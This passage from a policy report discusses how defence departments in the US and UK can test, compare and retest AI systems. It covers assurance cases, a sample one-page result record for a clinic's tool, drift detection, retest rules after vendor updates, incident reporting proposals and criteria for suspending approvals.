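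The 92% score supports only part of the first claim. The argument can also include facts that a score does not measure. Under the British directive, teams are to judge AI as part of the system around it, since some systems can tolerate wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable. A detector that misses small craters might be acceptable if engineers always inspect the chosen strip, but the programme would then need evidence that they do.

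If programmes set out their arguments under the same headings, a central team can see which claims lack evidence, even though it can't rank the arguments as it would scores. Suppose 40 of 60 systems have no evidence that users notice errors, a gap that an average accuracy score would not reveal. The team could develop one method for showing users planted errors and lend it to all 40 programmes.

The method's weakness is that a well-written argument can conceal thin evidence. Kapusta and colleagues do not set acceptable levels of performance or risk, so a programme can choose lenient ones. Powell and Oswald (2024) also make the assurance case the central document in their assurance framework for UK national security, but they warn that assurance can become rubber-stamping if the buyer doesn't examine it closely. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936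 directive*, Cockburn and Farrow found eight areas of difficulty in applying the British directive, including the adequacy of evidence and argument.

A reviewer from outside the programme could write the strongest objection to each claim, and the programme could answer in writing before approval. This should start early, while the air base can still write the night trial into the contract. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which tried out a prototype framework, found that assurance might be most valuable at an early stage when resources are limited.

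### A one-page result record

All of these comparisons depend on details that test reports often omit. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected more than 100,000 public results for 5,816 AI models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% each had results from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. These were public results rather than defence tests, but the department buys many of its models from the same companies.

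Existing documents don't fully solve the problem of comparing results across uses. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) point out in *EvalCards* that the original guidance for model cards doesn't link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a measure and the instructions the model received. They tried to fill in a short standard card for a small Qwen model from its published results. They found scores on 11 benchmarks but had to leave the measure blank for six, and they had no safety results to enter.

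A defence department could require a one-page record for every test. It would sit alongside the system card, which covers slower-changing matters. The template in The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, for example, includes legal, supply-chain, security and ethical questions as well as performance. This is how the record might look for the clinic's tool:

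| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Use** | Flags patients who need a follow-up appointment at one military clinic. Nurses phone everyone on the list. Threshold: all calls made within four weeks. |
| **Version** | Tool 3.2, with the vendor's standard settings, in the clinic's own records software |
| **Data** | 10,000 records from January to June 2026, which the vendor had not seen. Two doctors labelled each one. |
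| **Conditions** | Complete electronic records in English. One run, after a check that repeated runs gave the same output. |
| **Scores, with 95% intervals** | Found 180 of 200 patients: 90% (86–94%). Wrongly flagged 490 of 9,800: 5% (4.6–5.4%). Correct flags, 180 of 670: 27% (24–30%). **Failed the threshold:** 670 calls at 50 a week take over 13 weeks. |
| **Results by subgroup** | Aged 50 and over: found 113 of 120, or 94% (90–98%); wrongly flagged 210 of 2,880. Under 50: found 67 of 80, or 84% (76–92%); wrongly flagged 280 of 6,920. Women: found 79 of 90, or 88% (81–95%); wrongly flagged 170 of 3,410. Men: found 101 of 110, or 92% (87–97%); wrongly flagged 320 of 6,390. |
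| **Untested conditions** | Scanned or handwritten notes; records from other clinics; a full month of use by nurses |
| **Tester** | Government test team, independent of the vendor. The named lead answers questions and corrects mistakes. |
| **Expiry date** | 31 October 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes the tool |

A second clinic could use this page without repeating the whole test. If its patients are similar and its nurses can phone 200 people a week, they would finish the call list in less than four weeks, so the clinic could reasonably buy a tool that the first clinic should have rejected. If the second clinic keeps half of its records on paper, it can use the list of untested conditions to decide what to try first.

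Programmes will be tempted to leave untested conditions off that list. The Department of Defense's manual already tells test organisations to define the full range of operating conditions and collect evidence across it, so a reviewer can check the list against the conditions in that range that were not tested.

The record also needs enough detail for readers to trace a headline figure. Reuel and colleagues cite GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH", which is its accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, one version of the benchmark. A reader who sees "92% on runway damage" should be able to find the test set, the part of it that testers used, and the scoring rule.

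### Whether common scores mean anything

People who buy or oversee AI tend to want common scores. The Federation of American Scientists argues that vendors should have to take part in benchmark tests before the department awards a contract, and that purchasing officers should use the results in their decisions. Without common measures, a congressional committee would have to read hundreds of reports that each define success differently. Rules alone won't prevent these differences. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 UK and EU documents on AI assurance in public services and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies.

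Common tests are also fast. In November 2025, the UK Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced a platform that can assess up to 100 models at once on performance, reliability, robustness and security. Suppliers whose models do well move on to fuller testing. A September 2026 competition for AI that controls swarms used this approach. The Defence AI Centre gave suppliers a common dataset for the first stage and planned more representative data for those that advanced.

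Many testers reply that only a test of the mission is informative. CNAS notes that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that testers can't safely generalise from particular tests to a purchase, partly because the system around a model changes quickly. The British directive requires a team that shows good performance somewhere other than the final system to analyse the differences and deal with them.

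The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the Federation also wants to prioritise benchmarks for particular uses over broad commercial ones, and the Defence AI Centre describes its platform as a way to choose products for further testing. The Centre goes too far in saying that automated evaluation will ultimately give the same insight as more intensive reviews, since an automated test of a crater detector, for example, can't establish whether tired engineers will trust the detector too much.

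The remaining dispute, over whether common tests predict success in the field, is factual, and a department can settle it separately for each kind of use. Suppose it puts ten detectors through the common test and then a field trial, which gives 45 pairs to compare. If the test and the trial rank 40 of those pairs in the same order, an air base can safely use the common test to shorten its list. If they agree on only 25, the common test is hardly better than tossing a coin, which would match the trial on about 22. The trial has to include some detectors with low common scores so that the department can learn how many good products the common test rejects.

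Even if a common test predicts performance well for runway detectors, that is no evidence that it does so for clinical systems, so an average across all the department's systems would still be meaningless. Congress could get a more useful summary from the result records. For example, a briefing might report that 70 of 95 major systems have a current record, that 12 of those 70 fail their own thresholds, and that nobody has tested the other 25. It could then list the five systems with the highest expected harm from errors and show which of them are untested.

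## Retesting when models or conditions change

The clinic's result record expires on 31 October 2027, but it could be out of date much sooner. It covers version 3.2 of the tool, working on complete electronic records, with nurses who phone everyone on the list. If any of that changes, the clinic will be using an untested system.

Four kinds of change matter most. The vendor may update the model. The programme may rewrite the instructions or connect a new tool, such as a search of the headquarters' archive. Users may give the model new tasks, as when officers who trust the summariser with catering contracts start pasting in orders. Operating conditions may change, for example when the air base buys a drone with a different camera. New tasks are the hardest to notice, because they can spread through an office without anyone deciding on them.

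US rules already cover some of this. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) notes that the US defence department's manual on AI testing requires programme managers to have ways of detecting and responding to changes in performance after deployment. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) says that no company should be able to "materially modify" an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It doesn't define "materially", so a department needs its own rule about which changes count.

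### Data, model and concept drift

Data drift is a change in the inputs. Suppose 20% of the summariser's test documents were longer than 40 pages, but 35% of last month's 500 documents were. Chance would explain a difference of only about 3.5 points, and this one is 15. Testers can make this comparison without grading any summaries. The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a slide deck from 2024, lists a software library that measures drift between datasets. Data drift may do no harm, but here it would be a good reason to recheck the results for long documents.

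Model drift, in the narrow sense, is a change in the model itself, so that the same input gives a different output, though some writers use the term for any fall in performance. Testers can detect a change in the model by running the same 200 documents every week with the same settings. If about six documents usually switch between pass and fail each week, but 25 switch one week, the vendor has probably changed something, even if the average score is the same.

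Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input. If doctors adopt a guideline under which more patients need a follow-up, the clinic's tool will start missing patients it was previously right not to flag, even though the tool and the records have not changed. To detect this, doctors can relabel 200 old records under the current rules without seeing the old labels. If the new labels differ from the old ones more than two doctors normally differ from each other, the old labels are probably out of date.

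None of these checks would detect a change in how users behave. Officers might open the original documents for the first month and then stop, so the headquarters should occasionally repeat its trial with planted omissions.

### Which changes need which tests

A regression run repeats a fixed set of earlier tests to find anything that used to work and no longer does. It can usually run overnight. A simple rule could use it for the smallest changes and add to it for larger ones:

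| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Security fix, new server, small edit to the instructions | Regression run |
| New model version, retraining, new safety filter, new tool or data source | Regression run, common core, and the parts of the use profile that the change could affect |
| New use, new kind of user, new equipment or environment, fewer human checks, permission to act without approval | New risk rating, the tests above, and new operational testing for any use above level 1 |

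If a system fails the regression run, the change should move down a row in the table. A vendor's description of a change is a poor guide to its effect, since adding even one sentence can greatly alter a language model's answers.

Testers should compare each new version with the one the department approved, not the one just before it. Suppose the rule allows recall to fall by two points, and each of six updates to the runway detector lowers recall by one point. Every update would pass a comparison with the previous version, but the base would end up with a detector whose recall is six points lower than the approved version's.

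Approvals also need a time limit, in case everyone misses a change. Courtney recommends updating the assurance case for every fielded AI system once a year. Each retest uses up some of the independent test set, so the team should save part of it for later. Saving data also helps because, according to the CDAO's slides, teams almost always get their first split between training and test data wrong.

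### One update, three programmes

Suppose three programmes use the same summariser: the headquarters for operational orders, a supply office for catering contracts, and a hospital for clinical notes. The vendor releases version 5, giving notice and keeping version 4 running for a while, as its contract requires.

The central team runs both versions on 400 shared documents. Version 4 produces 348 acceptable summaries (87%) and version 5 produces 364 (91%). But the gain of 16 is the net result of 30 documents that only version 5 handled well and 14 that only version 4 did. Staff read those 14 and find that in nine of them, the new version left out a limit that appeared inside a table. They publish the result for every document, and each programme then does its own part:

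| Who | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central team, once for everybody | Version and settings, security, the 400 documents, repeated runs, changed conditions | Better on average, with a new weakness on tables; published on day 6 |
| Supply office | 20 contracts through its own software | No problems; switches on day 8 |
| Hospital | Its own instructions, 200 pairs of notes that differ only in the patient's sex, and 100 summaries graded by doctors | No gap between the sexes; switches on day 18 |
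| Headquarters | 299 orders that contain a limit, some of them in tables | Four limits omitted; stays on version 4 |

The headquarters is right to refuse an update that is better on average, because its threshold allows no omissions. It could ask the vendor for a fix, or have its own software turn tables into sentences before the model reads them. The second option changes the system, so it would require retesting. If version 5 then passed, the headquarters should still repeat the trial with planted omissions before switching, because officers who have learned to spot version 4's mistakes may miss version 5's.

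If the common core takes six staff-days, running it once centrally saves 12 staff-days for these three programmes and 174 for thirty offices. At present the department might get little of this benefit because, according to Courtney, testers in one service do not by default give any weight to another service's certification of a model, even for a closely similar use.

The same problem is bigger on GenAI.mil, the department's own chatbot hub, which had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents by July 2026, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). When a vendor updates a model, every agent built on it can change at once, and nobody could retest them all by hand. Each agent's owner could instead save five typical requests with acceptable answers. After an update, a harness could rerun all 500,000 requests for about $25,000, at five cents each, and alert only the owners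 whose results had changed.

### New models within 30 days

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026) tells the CDAO to agree a delivery schedule with vendors so that the department can deploy the newest models within 30 days of their release. Meeting that deadline is to be a primary criterion for buying models in future. Read literally, this requirement does not oblige any programme to switch to a new model, so the headquarters could stay on version 4.

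The incentives in the strategy discourage retesting, though. The CDAO ranks many of the department's AI projects by speed and impact, and figures on usage and mission impact will largely decide which get more money. A manager who holds back an update for good reasons may look slow. The department could reduce this pressure by reporting overdue retests and failed updates alongside deployment times.

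#### The case for speed

Keeping an old model also carries risk. If an office summarises 20,000 documents a month, staying on version 4 would produce about 800 more bad summaries a month than version 5. An old model may also have weaknesses that attackers have had time to study. The strategy describes military AI as a race in which the department can't rely on models that are months or years old. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth has said the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks".

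However, authorisation may cause more delay than performance testing. Software needs an authority to operate, which is permission to run on a military network. Courtney reports that getting one routinely takes three to six months or longer, and that the Army may need a separate assessment for each setting. Edwards reports that Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said it can take up to two years. If a vendor releases a model every three months, a six-month authorisation would leave the department two versions behind even if it did no performance tests, so cutting the core from six days to three would make almost no difference.

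Courtney proposes matching the process to the risk. Low-risk office tools would get automated certification within 72 hours. Tools that support missions would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. Safety-critical systems would need a full assurance case, and only they would be likely to take more than 30 days.

#### The case against compressing tests

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that testing a model too quickly defeats the purpose of deploying it quickly. If nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and work around it, or they may trust it too much because it writes fluently and gives precise coordinates. The article calls testing once and deploying forever obsolete for models that change every few months.

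More worryingly, the article reports that Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. It also reports that the CDAO's Responsible AI staff began building clearer test processes in spring 2026, but some of them then left because of a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office. With fewer testers and more frequent updates, a department will have to skip some tests.

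The article is less reliable on the June memorandum. It says the memorandum requires new models to be deployed within a month, but the memorandum only orders the 120-day review of purchasing. The 30-day figure comes from the January strategy. The article also criticises the memorandum for making no office responsible for assurance. That is broadly true, although the White House did tell the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to submit standard test methods within 120 days. Those methods must cover how to keep high-security systems working after deployment.

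The amount of testing that fits into 30 days depends on the use. The common core fits easily, but showing that a summariser omits fewer than 0.1% of limits requires testing it on about 3,000 orders. At ten minutes per order, grading would occupy three officers for about a month. A sensible compromise would be to offer new models within 30 days for level 1 uses and keep the approved version for riskier uses until the tests for those uses are finished. This would comply with the strategy's wording and meet most of the article's objection, but the department would have to pay vendors to keep two versions running.

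### Monitoring systems in use

Courtney notes that the strategy's monthly reports concentrate on new capabilities, not on fielded ones whose performance may be declining. Programmes therefore need their own monitoring, and the simplest method is to grade a random sample of outputs.

Small samples reveal only large changes. If the supply office grades 100 summaries a month and 91% are normally acceptable, the 95% margin is about 5.6 points, so the office could easily miss a fall to 88%. Combining three months narrows the margin to 3.2 points but delays the warning. An office needs both the weekly run of fixed documents, which is better at detecting a change by the vendor, and the random sample, which can also reveal problems with new kinds of document.

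User reports can reveal failures that no tester had imagined. Filing one should take a single click, which saves the document, the output, the version and the settings. But the number of reports is a poor measure of quality. If 9% of 20,000 summaries are bad and users report 40, they have reported roughly one bad summary in 45. A fall from 40 reports to ten might mean that the tool has improved or that people have given up reporting. Users also can't report errors they never see, such as the patients missing from the clinic's list.

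### Sharing incident records

If the headquarters discovers the problem with tables, other offices that summarise orders need to hear about it before they switch. A bill in Congress would require a central system for this. Under the text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, released in May 2026, the defence secretary would appoint an official to collect reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities from across the department. An incident would be an event in which an AI system:

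- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside its approved limits;
- materially degrades mission performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions;
- could foreseeably have caused significant harm, even if it didn't.

The official would decide whether each case needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response, which could include retesting or restrictions on use. For department-wide cases, somebody would have to confirm that the fixes were in place before operational use could continue. The programme would also need a way to get logs and model information quickly, because investigators often can't reproduce a failure without them.

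The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), describes the definitions as extremely broad and says that no federal programme yet monitors AI incidents comprehensively. It also notes that the protection for contractors is limited. The department could not punish somebody for a good-faith report "alone", but could punish them for the report and something else. Vendors might therefore report less than Congress hopes. The broad definitions also make programmes harder to compare, because one might count every omitted limit as a material failure while another counted only those that reached a unit.

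The proposal is not yet law. The House passed its defence bill, including the incident programme, on 22 July 2026 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). After Thanksgiving, leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a final text (Defense Daily, *Defense Watch*). In early December, members were still arguing about other provisions (Yeni Şafak, *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*).

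The cross-functional team can act without waiting for Congress, because Section 1533 already directs it to help components collaborate. A good start would be a shared list of failures, with the model version, conditions and fix for each.

### Paying for retests in British contracts

The UK's directive, JSP 936, requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" and to continue assurance whenever somebody modifies a model. But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) says these duties have not yet become concrete contract terms.

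CSIS says the ministry still buys AI through a process built for physical equipment. Its standard contract conditions were written for things like patents and technical drawings, and don't properly cover training data or model weights. Contracts too often treat work after delivery as an optional extra, so monitoring depends on goodwill. The ministry's AI Model Arena can test a product before purchase, but nobody has defined how later checks should use the results. CSIS doesn't say how many contracts have these gaps.

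Its main remedy is to settle the details when the ministry awards the contract. The contract would list the events that prompt a decision on retraining, such as signs of drift, incident reports from operators, or a major change in the environment. It would name the person who decides and reserve money for monitoring and updates. Responsible AI Senior Officers would take routine decisions and send material changes up the approval chain.

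CSIS also wants a faster route for routine updates, citing the European Defence Agency's finding that defence AI needs updates too often for a full qualification each time. CSIS would count retraining on fresh data from the same kind of operation as routine. That seems too generous as a general rule, because a detector retrained on winter photographs might get worse on dry concrete. An overnight regression run would show whether it had.

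### Withdrawing an approval

Every approval should name someone who can suspend it within hours. This shouldn't be the programme manager, or anyone whose performance rating depends on how many people use AI. Where possible, a suspension should cover one use rather than the whole product, so that the supply office can keep its summariser when the headquarters has to stop using it for orders.

The official needs agreed triggers for suspending a tool, because a popular one is hard to take away. For the headquarters, they might be one omitted limit that reaches a unit, two consecutive monthly samples below the threshold, or any change the vendor makes without notice. It makes sense to suspend the tool on reasonable suspicion and reinstate it only on test results. A false alarm would mean the officers had to read whole documents for some days.

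Officers must still be able to condense orders themselves. Those who haven't done it for two years will be slow, and may also miss limits set out in an order. The headquarters could practise by switching the summariser off for one day each quarter. If the fallback is the previous version of the model, the contract must require the vendor to keep it available, because the department can't restore a model that the vendor has deleted.

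A suspension also has to reach everyone who uses the same version for the same purpose. The House committee's text would help by creating a registry of version histories and performance for AI on the department's shared platforms. The registry would not cover a tool that one programme bought for itself, so the central team would have to ask around to find that tool's users.
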